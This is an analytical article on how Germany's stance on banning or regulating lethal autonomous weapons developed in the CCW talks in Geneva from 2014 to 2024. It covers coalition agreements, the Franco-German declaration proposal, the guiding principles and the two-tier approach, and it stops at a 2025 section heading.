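# Germany's position on banning or regulating autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2024

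## The Geneva weapons talks and Germany's position at their start

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. Since 2013, German governments have wanted to outlaw weapons beyond human control worldwide, but Germany has not joined the states that demand a new treaty banning all autonomous weapons. It has pursued its aim mostly in Geneva, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause needless suffering. In November 2024, Germany's *Working Paper* (2024) still called the convention's expert group the "key international forum" on the subject.

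### What an autonomous weapon is

Missile defence is the usual example of a weapon that already comes close. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Dahlmann and Dickow, describes the six steps the US military follows for attacks on targets not planned in advance: find a possible target, fix its position and identity, track it, decide how to attack and obtain approval, engage it, and assess the result. A missile defence system can find, fix and track an incoming missile by itself.

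Accounts differ on whether existing systems already select and engage targets autonomously. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, says existing systems are autonomous only in the first three steps, and that autonomous selection and engagement would be new. Dahlmann and Dickow, then researchers at the Berlin think tank SWP, hold that air defence systems already select and engage targets without human intervention, though only in simple, clearly structured surroundings. They would regard a weapon as new if it could do the same in complex, constantly changing situations.

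A ban that defines autonomous weapons as all weapons that can pick and attack a target by themselves may also cover air defences that states already own. Dahlmann and Dickow report that most CCW members, including Germany, reject a definition that broad. The talks have produced no agreed definition. According to SWP (2022), German usage now follows a distinction that France proposed in 2021 and Germany supports. Fully autonomous weapons operate entirely outside human control, while partially autonomous weapons have autonomous functions but stay under human control. Campaigners use "fully autonomous weapons" to mean autonomous weapons in general.

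The distinction depends on human control, which also has no agreed legal definition. Roughly, it means that a person understands what the weapon is about to do, decides whether to use force, and can still intervene.

### Why states began to discuss them

Human Rights Watch published a first long report on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and in spring 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council calling for a moratorium. Twenty states, including Germany, responded in the debate. Several governments thought the matter belonged in a disarmament forum, and on 15 November 2013 the CCW's members agreed to hold a first meeting on it. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2014), counted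 44 states that had spoken publicly on the subject by then, all for the first time that year.

Their worries were partly legal. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Many delegates doubted that software could make such judgements, and asked who would be responsible for a machine's mistake. Others objected on moral grounds to any machine deciding to kill a person, however accurately it aimed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued at the 2014 meeting that well-designed weapons might behave more ethically than human soldiers, and that a ban would be premature. He still supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and on whether the humanitarian benefits were attainable.

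Most delegations also agreed that the weapons they were discussing did not yet exist. Supporters of a ban saw this as the reason to hurry. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, opened the first meeting by complaining that international law too often responds only after the suffering has happened. His speech, in UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as an exception. Sceptics saw a reason to wait. Spain thought a moratorium premature until states had defined its scope, and the Czech Republic said the case was nothing like blinding lasers.

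### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty with general provisions and separate protocols that restrict particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Most existing protocols limit how armed forces may use a weapon rather than ban it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the only one that bans a weapon preventively, which is why it is popular with campaigners. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

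The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. The next year's *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) put their number at 121. If 120 of them wanted a mandate to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons and one objected, there would be no mandate and negotiations would not begin.

Russia nearly blocked a formal expert group in December 2016, when the members were deciding whether to set one up. It had repeatedly called such a group premature. The peace researcher Schörnig (2016) writes in *Rückt ein Verbot von „Killer Robots“ näher?* that the outcome stayed uncertain until the end, when Russia announced that it would not stand in the way. The group's mandate was only to talk, and a mandate to negotiate binding law would be much harder for a reluctant government to accept.

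States can avoid a veto by negotiating elsewhere. After CCW talks on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions failed to reach consensus, willing states concluded treaties on both outside the CCW. But such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states most able to build autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

Each year from 2014 to 2016, the CCW held an informal four- or five-day meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, with no power to negotiate. The chair of each meeting wrote a report on his own responsibility, so no government had to endorse the contents. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all CCW members. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the group adopts its reports by consensus. The change made the talks more official and extended members' veto to the text of the reports.

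### Which weapons, and in what legal form

Any international rule on autonomous weapons has to specify which weapons it forbids and whether it is legally binding. Governments can be strict on one question and lax on the other, so Germany's position is hard to follow unless one considers them separately. Three options have dominated the debate.

| Option | Which weapons it forbids | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
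| Ban treaty | Autonomous weapons as a class, before they spread | Binding on the states that join |
| Political declaration | None in law; it states principles such as human control | A political commitment only |
| Two-tier approach | One group of autonomous weapons, with rules for the others | Binding if states put it in a treaty or protocol; the approach itself does not decide this |

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban treaty, preferably as a new CCW protocol. At the first meeting in May 2014, five participants called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. By December 2016, 19 did, but Schörnig found no leading developer of military technology among them. Germany and France proposed a political declaration in 2017. The two-tier approach became prominent later, and in May 2023 Germany spoke for 52 states in favour of working out prohibitions and regulations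 together.

### What Germany said at the start

Germany's commitment on autonomous weapons predates the Geneva meetings. In late 2013 the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) formed a government and set out its programme in *Deutschlands Zukunft gestalten*. The parties had quarrelled over buying armed drones, and the sentence on autonomous weapons was part of their compromise. Darmstädter Signal (2013), a group of soldiers critical of German defence policy, reproduced the German text. In translation, the text commits Germany to advocating the inclusion of armed unmanned aircraft in international disarmament and arms control regimes, and to working to outlaw, under international law, fully automated weapon systems that take the decision to use weapons away from humans.

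The German phrase for the aim is "völkerrechtliche Ächtung". *Ächtung* derives from *Acht*, an old legal penalty that removed an offender from the law's protection, and can now mean anything from moral condemnation to legal prohibition. Dahlmann and Dickow translate the 2013 phrase as an "international ban", and elsewhere write of outlawing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Where does Germany stand on autonomous weapons?* (2020) translates the related verb *ächten*, in the 2018 coalition agreement, as "condemn". The adjective *völkerrechtlich*, "under international law", favours reading the 2013 phrase as a legal prohibition, but the sentence mentions no treaty, forum or date.

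It also describes the weapons loosely, as "fully automated" systems, a term that might cover an air defence battery that fires without waiting for its crew. The parties presumably had something more advanced in mind, since Germany later rejected definitions that would cover existing systems. The 2018 coalition agreement used the term "autonomous" instead.

At the Geneva meeting on 13 May 2014, according to Wareham's summary, Germany declared that it did not intend to have any weapons that take life-and-death decisions away from human control. It called human control "indispensable", invoked the rights to life and dignity, and said that "we cannot take humans out of the loop". It wanted other states to share this understanding. On the last day, the delegation repeated the point, this time using the term "meaningful human control", and welcomed how widely participants shared its view. It also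 asked for more work on definitions and more openness about the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons.

Neither summary contains a call for a treaty. Germany supported only further debate in the CCW, and Wareham did not list it among the supporters of a ban in 2014 or 2015. This position was softer than the promise in the coalition agreement, made only months before the first meeting, to work for outlawing the weapons under international law. Other governments went further. Austria, which was not yet calling for a treaty, asked for a freeze on current programmes. Croatia, whose closing statement in 2014 closely resembled Germany's opening one, said a year later that an international prohibition should not be "unthinkable". Timing may partly explain Germany's softer line, since the first meeting was meant for orientation and hardly any government arrived with a finished policy.

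A state could endorse human control, as Germany did in 2014 and again at the 2015 meeting, without saying whether it wanted a binding rule, because there was no agreement on what "meaningful human control" implied. Wareham explained in 2015 that the campaign considered a duty to keep such control equivalent to a ban on weapons without it. But Pakistan found the notion vague and refused to accept it as an alternative to a prohibition. France also called the concept too vague, and the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate" levels of human judgement.

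Germany's nuclear policy may help explain its caution on autonomous weapons. The federal government's annual disarmament report, *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2015* (2016), notes that many states were demanding that nuclear weapons be outlawed (*Ächtung*). The government replied that concrete progress was possible only if the states that own them agreed. Applied to autonomous weapons, the same reasoning would favour a forum that includes the military powers, even if each has a veto. This is an inference from a different field, but it fits Germany's attachment to the CCW.

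### A German chair, two ministries and four ministers

Germany's most visible role in the early talks was procedural. Ambassador Michael Biontino, Germany's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015), led the technical session in 2014. He then chaired the whole expert meeting in April 2015 and, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the next one in April 2016.

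As chair, Biontino could shape what states talked about. Before the 2015 meeting he circulated a "food-for-thought" paper and invited governments to submit their views in writing, which five did. The campaign had pressed in its letter for more attention to ethics and international security, and the programme gave two sessions to such overarching issues, which the CCW had rarely taken up before. Thirty invited speakers, ten of them women, opened the discussions, whereas the first meeting had 18 speakers, none of them women. Biontino told UN Geneva that the intention had been to give all relevant issues room "in a balanced way".

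At the end, Biontino presented a 27-page report in a personal capacity, not as a German position paper. Chairing probably made it harder for Germany to campaign for its own preferred outcome, since a chair who needs consensus cannot look partisan. After the GGE took over, it had to cancel its first session in 2017 because member states had not paid their contributions. Biontino then convened an informal event in Geneva on 30 August, where Wareham (2017), in *Intervention at Germany’s informal event on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, again demanded a ban protocol.

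The Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry jointly shape Germany's position on autonomous weapons. The Foreign Office conducts the diplomacy, and the Defence Ministry represents the armed forces, which would have to use these weapons or do without them. In the early years the Foreign Office seems to have done most of the work. The Defence Ministry's 2016 White Paper did not mention military robotics, and in 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow were still urging the two ministries to deal with the issue "intensively and jointly".

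Germany had four foreign ministers between 2014 and 2024. Frank-Walter Steinmeier (SPD) served from December 2013 to January 2017, a period that covers all the informal expert meetings. Sigmar Gabriel (SPD) followed until March 2018, Heiko Maas (SPD) until December 2021, and Annalena Baerbock (Greens) until May 2025. The Franco-German proposal of 2017 was made while Gabriel was minister, but Maas later had to defend it.

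## The proposal for a political declaration, 2017 to 2020

France and Germany put their joint proposal to the GGE at its first session, from 13 to 17 November 2017. Germany had a caretaker government at the time because the parties had not formed a new coalition after the September election. Maas took over the proposal when he succeeded Gabriel as foreign minister four months later.

### The Franco-German paper

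The proposal, submitted to the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts as working paper CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, had three parts: a political declaration, a code of conduct and a committee of technical experts.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) describes a declaration in which CCW members would affirm that they wanted to keep human control over lethal force. By August 2018 the proposal had become slightly more detailed. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) mentions principles such as the necessity of human control and the importance of human accountability, with elements of transparency and technology review. A government that signed would have made a public promise that others could hold it to, but it would not have taken on a legal duty and could have kept buying any weapon that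 existing law allowed.

Wareham reports that France and Germany also wanted the CCW to produce the code of conduct in 2018. Such codes usually turn principles into practices, like procedures for testing weapons or training crews. A state that adopted one would have committed to more specific behaviour than under the declaration, but the commitment would still not have been legally binding.

The committee of technical experts would have advised governments on the state of the technology but would not have limited their weapons. Such advice was sensible because the governments disagreed on whether autonomous weapons could exist in the foreseeable future.

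In the same session France and Germany argued that a prohibition was premature. This is hard to reconcile with the promise in the 2013 coalition agreement unless the declaration was a first step toward a binding instrument, and the proposal did not oblige anyone to go further.

The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the idea in November 2017. Bulgaria and Luxembourg had joined them by April 2018, when Italy also expressed interest, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. The military powers, whose objections were the main reason for choosing a soft instrument, did not want it either. According to Wareham, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures. By the end of 2018 the United States had explicitly rejected any political declaration in the CCW.

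### The proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

Support for a ban was growing in the meantime. In April 2018, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti brought the number of states calling for one to 26, according to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Unlike the others, China supported banning only the use of the weapons, not their development.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. The treaty would have required states to keep humans in control of an autonomous weapon's "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets.

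The proposal was similar in substance to the Franco-German one, since both rested on human control, but their legal effects differed greatly. A state that joined a treaty requiring human control over target selection and attack could not lawfully use a weapon that lacked it, so the requirement would work as a prohibition. If the same words appeared in a political declaration, a state that signed it could still use such a weapon and would face only criticism.

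The Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean proposal would have committed states to negotiate a treaty, which would have bound them only after they had agreed on a text and joined it. But the negotiating mandate needed consensus, and the group recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 instead of negotiations.

Germany backed only the declaration, although a government could have supported both a declaration and a treaty. The United Nations report records a feeling in the group that the options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive", and a declaration in 2018 could have led to a treaty later.

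### What Maas wanted banned and what he pursued

CDU, CSU and SPD renewed their coalition in early 2018. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, quotes their agreement in English as saying that the parties "reject autonomous weapon systems devoid of human control" and want them "proscribed around the world". The 2013 agreement had referred to "fully automated" systems and used "under international law" instead of "around the world", so the new wording was clearer about the weapons but vaguer about the law. Maas could therefore pursue a non-binding text without contradicting what the agreement literally said.

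Foreign Minister Maas raised the subject in his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 28 September 2018. In *Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate*, Maas (2018) warned of weapons that "kill without any human control" and asked other governments to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!" Germany's initiative in Geneva at the time was the political declaration, which could not legally ban anything. Listeners who had not followed the talks would probably have expected a draft treaty.

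Maas was more specific on 15 March 2019, when he opened a conference in Berlin on arms control and new technologies. He wanted new rules in four areas, listing autonomous weapons first, followed by missiles, cyberspace and biotechnology. In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, Maas (2019) argued that machines that decide over life and death "entirely beyond human control" attack human dignity. He said they are also open to manipulation and error, and would make arms races and "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict automatically, almost inevitable.

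Maas then said that Germany wanted to "enshrine the principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons systems" internationally, and would thereby take "a major step" towards a global prohibition of fully autonomous weapons. The prohibition would be narrower than the principle, covering only weapons outside human control. Maas did not say what kind of document would enshrine the principle. A week later, Shalal wrote for Reuters in *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'* that Maas was pushing a non-binding declaration rather than a global ban because the United States, Russia and China opposed a ban.

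The historical example in Maas's Berlin speech fits poorly with the choice of a political declaration over a treaty. He told the story of Fritz Haber, the chemist who helped the German army use poison gas in the First World War, and complained that states had prohibited such weapons only in 1925, after tens of thousands of soldiers had died. That prohibition was a treaty. Maas added that the taboo was being broken again in Syria, so he was not suggesting that a treaty guarantees compliance. He also told the audience that stifling technology would be "fatal" for a high-tech exporting country like Germany, a worry that sceptics of a ban shared.

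On 26 September 2019 the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of foreign ministers led by France and Germany, issued a declaration on autonomous weapons at a meeting in New York attended by more than 50 foreign ministers. The alliance asked states to help the GGE develop a "normative and operational framework" and to promote the group's eleven guiding principles worldwide. The declaration contains no call for a ban or a treaty, and it mentions human control only in the attached principles. The ministers wanted the production, use and transfer of future weapons with autonomous functions to rest on international law and "state-control", which is a much weaker demand than human control because a state can have firm control of a weapon that selects its own targets. Maas had personally put the subject on the agenda, but the result fell well short of what he had asked for in Berlin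 six months earlier.

The CCW's members adopted the principles in Geneva on 15 November 2019. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), Maas called the decision a big step towards "a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" but admitted that Germany was far from its objective. The ministry described the principles as the "first politically binding regulations" on the subject and said that many of the ideas in them came from the Franco-German draft declaration.

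Throughout these fourteen months, Maas sought to ban only fully autonomous weapons. He pursued a declaration, a ministerial appeal and a list of principles, none of which would have been legally binding.

### The eleven guiding principles

The GGE had affirmed ten of the principles in August 2018 and added one in 2019. Three of them concern human responsibility:

- Principle (b) requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this over a weapon's whole life cycle.
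- Principle (c), the one added in 2019, deals with the interaction between humans and machines. It should ensure that any use complies with international law, but it may take various forms and occur at various stages. How much of it a weapon needs depends on the weapon and the setting.
- Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

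According to the other eight principles, international humanitarian law applies to all weapons, and states must review whether new ones are lawful. States should guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, assess risks during development, and consider whether the technology could help armies obey the law. They should not describe machines as if they were human, and their measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle affirms the CCW as an appropriate framework.

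A state can assign responsibility for a weapon more easily than it can ensure human control over it. If a commander releases a weapon that then chooses its own targets for several days, the state could name that commander as responsible and point to an intact chain of command, although nobody decided on any single attack or could have stopped it. Whether principle (c) would rule this out depends on how one reads the "quality and extent" of the interaction, for which the principle sets no minimum.

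None of the eleven principles is legally binding. They are neither a protocol nor an amendment to the CCW, and the GGE affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principles that humanitarian law applies and that states must review new weapons reflect binding duties, but those duties come from older law. Maas spoke of "red lines", but no principle identifies a weapon that states may not build or use.

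The agreement still had some value for Germany. Russia and the United States, which had resisted politically binding measures in 2017, accepted the principles in 2019, although probably neither regarded them as a constraint. The members also agreed to work towards a framework by their review conference in 2021, which kept the question open.

### What the critics said

Campaigners had hoped for a much faster process, and by their timetable the declaration looked like a detour. In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) asked states to agree that November to negotiate a new CCW protocol, which it thought they could conclude by the end of 2019.

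Before the Berlin conference, Human Rights Watch (2019) urged Germany to work with like-minded countries on a ban treaty. Wareham, who worked for both Human Rights Watch and the campaign, argued that political declarations and promises of transparency would be "insufficient". The Nobel laureate Jody Williams, who had led the campaign against landmines, told reporters in Berlin, "You cannot lead from the rear." The roboticist Noel Sharkey thought that if Germany supported a ban, the rest of Europe would soon follow. This was rather optimistic, because France was reluctant.

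The campaign had commissioned the market research company Ipsos to survey 26 countries. In Germany, 72 percent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 14 percent supported it and 14 percent were unsure. Average opposition across all the countries was 61 percent. Among the German opponents, 77 percent objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 60 percent worried about technical failures. The campaign had an interest in the result, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a majority this large. People who oppose the weapons could still prefer either a treaty or a declaration, so the figures support Maas's stated aim as much as the campaign's.

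Frank Sauer, a German political scientist who went with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to the August 2018 talks, made a more careful objection. He told ECFR that a political declaration was "in fact a good first step", but warned that some countries might support it in order to make it the last one. The talks could then end with a declaration but without the ban that the coalition agreement had promised. This could happen even if Germany acted in good faith, because reluctant governments could sign, say that the CCW had dealt with the matter, and refuse any further mandate.

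The declaration of September 2019 drew similar complaints. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) told ministers to start negotiations at once. Human Rights Watch (2019) welcomed the attention from so many foreign ministers but called the text unambitious and ambiguous. The ambiguous term was "normative framework", which some governments understood as guidelines that would leave international law unchanged and others as a new treaty. Governments on both sides could accept this wording, which helps to explain why so many endorsed the declaration.

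### Would a treaty without the major powers have achieved more?

Defenders of Germany's position replied that the leading military powers opposed a treaty, that a ban without them would change little, and that Germany wanted to act together with France.

The first claim is mostly right. Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated in November 2018 that they would not support treaty negotiations. Shalal also counted China among the opponents, but Human Rights Watch listed it among the 29 states that wanted a ban, with the note "on use only". Such a ban would still let China develop and stockpile the weapons, so its support was limited, but it did not oppose a ban outright.

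Germany's wish to stay aligned with France is also a plausible reason for its choice. ECFR explains that Germany valued a common position with Paris even more after Donald Trump's election in 2016, and that France was unwilling to support a full ban. In March 2018 the campaign criticised Germany for going along with France's reluctance. Breaking with its closest partner over weapons that did not yet exist would have damaged Germany's diplomatic relations. But this reason does not show that a declaration would restrain anyone.

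The remaining claim is that a ban without the military powers would change little. Germany had joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In September 2017, two months before the Franco-German paper, Germany was promoting that treaty as one of its chairs. Germany (2017) announced a UN resolution that it hoped would win more votes than the treaty had members, as a sign that membership could still grow. So the German government did not regard treaties without the military powers as pointless in general.

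Weapons treaties that some major powers have not joined have a mixed record. Wareham called the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions "enormously effective" without those powers, but offered no figures. The cluster munitions treaty has clearly changed what its members own, because it requires them to destroy their stocks. Germany finished destroying its own in 2015. But the treaty has not restrained states outside it when they thought they needed the weapon. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in the war that began in 2022, and the United States started supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania, a member that felt threatened by Russia, left the treaty in March 2025.

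A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face greater difficulties than the ban on cluster munitions. Inspectors can count cluster bombs and watch their destruction. Human control depends partly on software and on how a crew uses it, so the same drone might be lawful only with an operator. Armies also fear that an enemy whose machines react faster than people would have a decisive advantage, and few of them thought cluster munitions would give an enemy such an advantage.

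These are reasons to expect little from a treaty, but they favour a declaration only if the military powers would have joined one and kept to it. In 2017 several of them refused even to discuss a declaration, and the text they accepted in 2019 required them to give up nothing. A treaty among willing states would have bound its members, including Germany, and given campaigners a legal standard by which to judge other states. But Germany would have risked losing the only forum where it could still discuss the subject with Russia and the United States, and it was not prepared to take that risk. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) still called the CCW the appropriate forum, "notably because of its multilateral nature".

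## The proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, 2021 to 2024

The CCW's members had given themselves until their review conference in December 2021 to work towards a framework on autonomous weapons. In a paper dated 27 September 2021, France and Germany outlined what the framework could contain. They proposed that states give up fully autonomous weapons and accept conditions on all other weapons with autonomous functions. This became known as the two-tier approach. The two countries no longer mentioned a political declaration.

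### What the proposal would forbid and allow

Under the outline, states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human chain of command and control". Each state would take the necessary measures at home.

The word "completely" makes the prohibition very narrow. If a commander sends a drone to find and destroy tanks, nobody approves the individual attacks, but the drone is still acting on the commander's orders, so it is not completely outside the chain of command. A weapon would probably have to choose its own missions to be prohibited, and few armies would want one. In April 2024, Al-Dailami, Nastić and other opposition members of the Bundestag complained in *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* that they could not see where the line between fully and partially autonomous weapons ran in practice. They asked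 the government about a weapon that its operators could only start and abort.

The rules for partially autonomous weapons, such as the tank-hunting drone, would therefore have to provide most of the restraint. Before buying the drone, an army would have to review whether it is lawful and test whether it behaves predictably. Commanders and operators would need to understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and explain afterwards what it did. For each mission, a commander would set the objective, the types of target, and limits on area and duration. During the mission, a person would have to approve any substantial change to these, and the operators would need a communication link and a way to switch the drone off. Afterwards, the state would have to investigate any credible allegation of a breach of humanitarian law.

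These duties are fairly demanding, but they have gaps. The operators must be able to switch the drone off "unless technically not feasible", and an enemy may make this impossible by jamming the radio link when they most need to intervene. It is also unclear whether a person must approve each target. Humans must "take critical decisions over the use of force", but a commander could arguably do that by setting the limits of the mission in advance.

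In a revised version of 9 August 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) asked the GGE to seek consensus on a "two-tier approach", in which states should "outlaw" fully autonomous weapons and "regulate" the others. The revision kept most of the duties but dropped the committee of technical experts that France and Germany had proposed in 2017 and again in 2021.

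The seven states also argued that weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law are already "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control are therefore unlawful. This conclusion follows only if a weapon cannot comply with the law without human control. Supporters can defend this premise by saying that the law addresses people, who have to make the judgements it requires. But someone who thinks, as Arkin did in 2014, that a well-designed machine might behave better than a soldier need not accept the premise.

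### The legal form of the proposal

The sponsors did not ask for a binding protocol in either paper. They wrote of a "normative and operational framework", the ambiguous term that had annoyed campaigners in 2019, and of commitments that states should make. These commitments could go in either a treaty or a declaration. The rules for partially autonomous weapons were to take effect largely through national measures.

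The claim that existing law already forbids the worst weapons makes a prohibition easier to accept, since states would only be confirming obligations they already have. But it also weakens the case for a treaty, because a declaration would be enough to confirm existing law.

Other governments proposed the same structure and specified its legal form. Minor (*Laws for LAWS*, 2023) surveyed the papers that states submitted to the CCW in 2022. Chile and Mexico listed elements for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, drew up a roadmap towards a new protocol. Even the United States and some partners noted a consensus that weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law would be prohibited, and they recommended good practices that resembled the rules other states proposed. Minor concluded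 that governments broadly agreed on combining prohibitions with duties of human control but still disagreed on whether new law was necessary. The Franco-German outline and the seven-state paper took no position on that question.

### From Maas to Baerbock

The change began under Maas. The outline is dated 27 September 2021, the day after the federal election, and he remained in office until Baerbock succeeded him on 8 December. The outline also continued his policy, since he had already asked in Berlin in 2019 for human control over all lethal weapons and a ban on fully autonomous ones. Germany had five more partners in the seven-state paper, which dates from Baerbock's time in office, but the paper kept the division between forbidden and regulated weapons that she had inherited.

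Her government's programme fitted this division. In their coalition agreement of November 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely removed from human control, and promised to actively promote their international *Ächtung*. The word "completely" had not appeared in the 2013 or 2018 agreements, but France and Germany had used it two months earlier. Like the 2018 agreement, the new one did not mention a treaty. According to Al-Dailami and colleagues, the government later declined to explain the passage to parliament because it did not consider the coalition agreement an official government document.

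Baerbock herself seems to have said much less about autonomous weapons than Maas. Even in her speech in Geneva on 27 February 2023 to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for negotiating disarmament treaties, she gave the subject only three sentences (Baerbock 2023, *Speech by Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock at the Conference on Disarmament*). She warned of "killer robots" that could shoot at tanks, planes or other targets without human control, called for "clear rules for responsible behaviour", and said that humans must ultimately control new weapons. She did not call for a ban or a treaty, or mention the CCW or the two-tier approach. In UN debates on cyberattacks, which she discussed in the same passage, "responsible behaviour" usually refers to voluntary norms.

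Russia's war against Ukraine and nuclear arms control took up most of the speech, which partly explains the brevity. But Baerbock also discussed anti-personnel mines. Germany held the presidency of the Ottawa Convention that year, and she urged states outside it to join. She did not suggest that willing states negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they had on mines.

### How far Germany supported a binding protocol

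On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Çetin and Menninger's *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis* lists Germany among the 152 states that voted for it; four voted against and eleven abstained. The vote committed Germany to very little. In the UN General Assembly's *Letale autonome Waffensysteme* (2023), states reaffirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but they did not prohibit or regulate any weapon.

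The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published his report in July 2024 and repeated his call for a legally binding instrument by 2026. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, again titled *Letale autonome Waffensysteme* (2024), which adds international criminal law to the applicable law. Germany had welcomed the text in November and congratulated Austria, its main sponsor, on the broad support for it. Germany specifically praised the statement that the GGE remained central, and hoped that a meeting in New York in 2025 would "complement" the group's work.

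In a working paper submitted to the CCW on 15 November 2024, Germany promised to continue working towards an "effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons within the CCW and towards regulations for weapons with autonomous functions (Germany 2024). It called Guterres's report "valuable" and agreed with the many states that wanted both prohibitions and regulations. But it did not address his deadline or his demand for a binding instrument, and the paper does not contain the terms "legally binding" or "protocol".

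One can still read the paper as support for a protocol, because a protocol is the CCW's normal instrument for prohibiting a weapon and a prohibition without legal force would hardly be "effective". There is also some evidence that the government expressed this support at home. In April 2024, opposition members asked whether it would work for a binding agreement in the CCW. Fersen (2026), citing a Bundestag notice, writes in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that Berlin endorsed a legally binding CCW protocol in 2024. Fersen writes for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a group of Social Democrats critical of rearmament, and had no obvious reason to flatter the government.

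By 2024 Germany was probably willing to accept a binding protocol on fully autonomous weapons, provided that the CCW adopted it by consensus. This went further than the political declaration of 2017. But in the papers it submitted in Geneva, Germany did not insist on a binding agreement or set a date for one. It could therefore vote for a protocol, or accept a weaker document if other states refused one.

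Çetin and Menninger, who work for two German peace organisations, thought this was too little. In November 2024 they urged Germany to push harder for a binding instrument and to close the gap between its policy and the "feminist foreign policy" Baerbock had proclaimed. They pointed to the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024 after negotiations led by Germany and Namibia. The first draft called urgently for a binding instrument. In the final text, states promised only to continue discussing an instrument with urgency, without prejudging its nature. The change shows how hard agreement was, but it is weak evidence of what Germany wanted, since a state leading negotiations among all UN members has to find words that opponents of a treaty can accept.

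### The dispute over the forum

In a 2024 paper, Germany called the CCW "uniquely suited for this difficult endeavour". It still wanted to keep the military powers involved, and it believed agreement was within reach because most states seemed to agree on the importance of human control, even if they used different words for it.

Critics doubted that the CCW could produce any result. In a February 2023 paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which is close to the SPD, Minor argued that recent meetings had shown that states could not agree there on any meaningful outcome, legally or politically binding. If so, Germany gained nothing by being willing to settle for softer instruments. Minor wanted committed states to start negotiating through the General Assembly or in a process of their own. She expected clear legal standards to influence even the states that stayed out.

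The General Assembly has the advantage that it can decide by majority and is open to states that have never joined the CCW. Moving there need not mean restarting negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later with only those three states voting against. Germany voted for the treaty and joined it.

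In April 2024, opposition members asked the government whether Germany would prefer another forum if the CCW produced no binding result by the end of that year. The November working paper suggests that it would not, since Germany asked the CCW's members to use the time remaining in the GGE's mandate, which ran to 2026.

### Germany joins the call to negotiate, 2025

From 2023 the GGE had a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". From 2024 its Dutch chair circulated successive drafts of these elements, which delegates called the rolling text.

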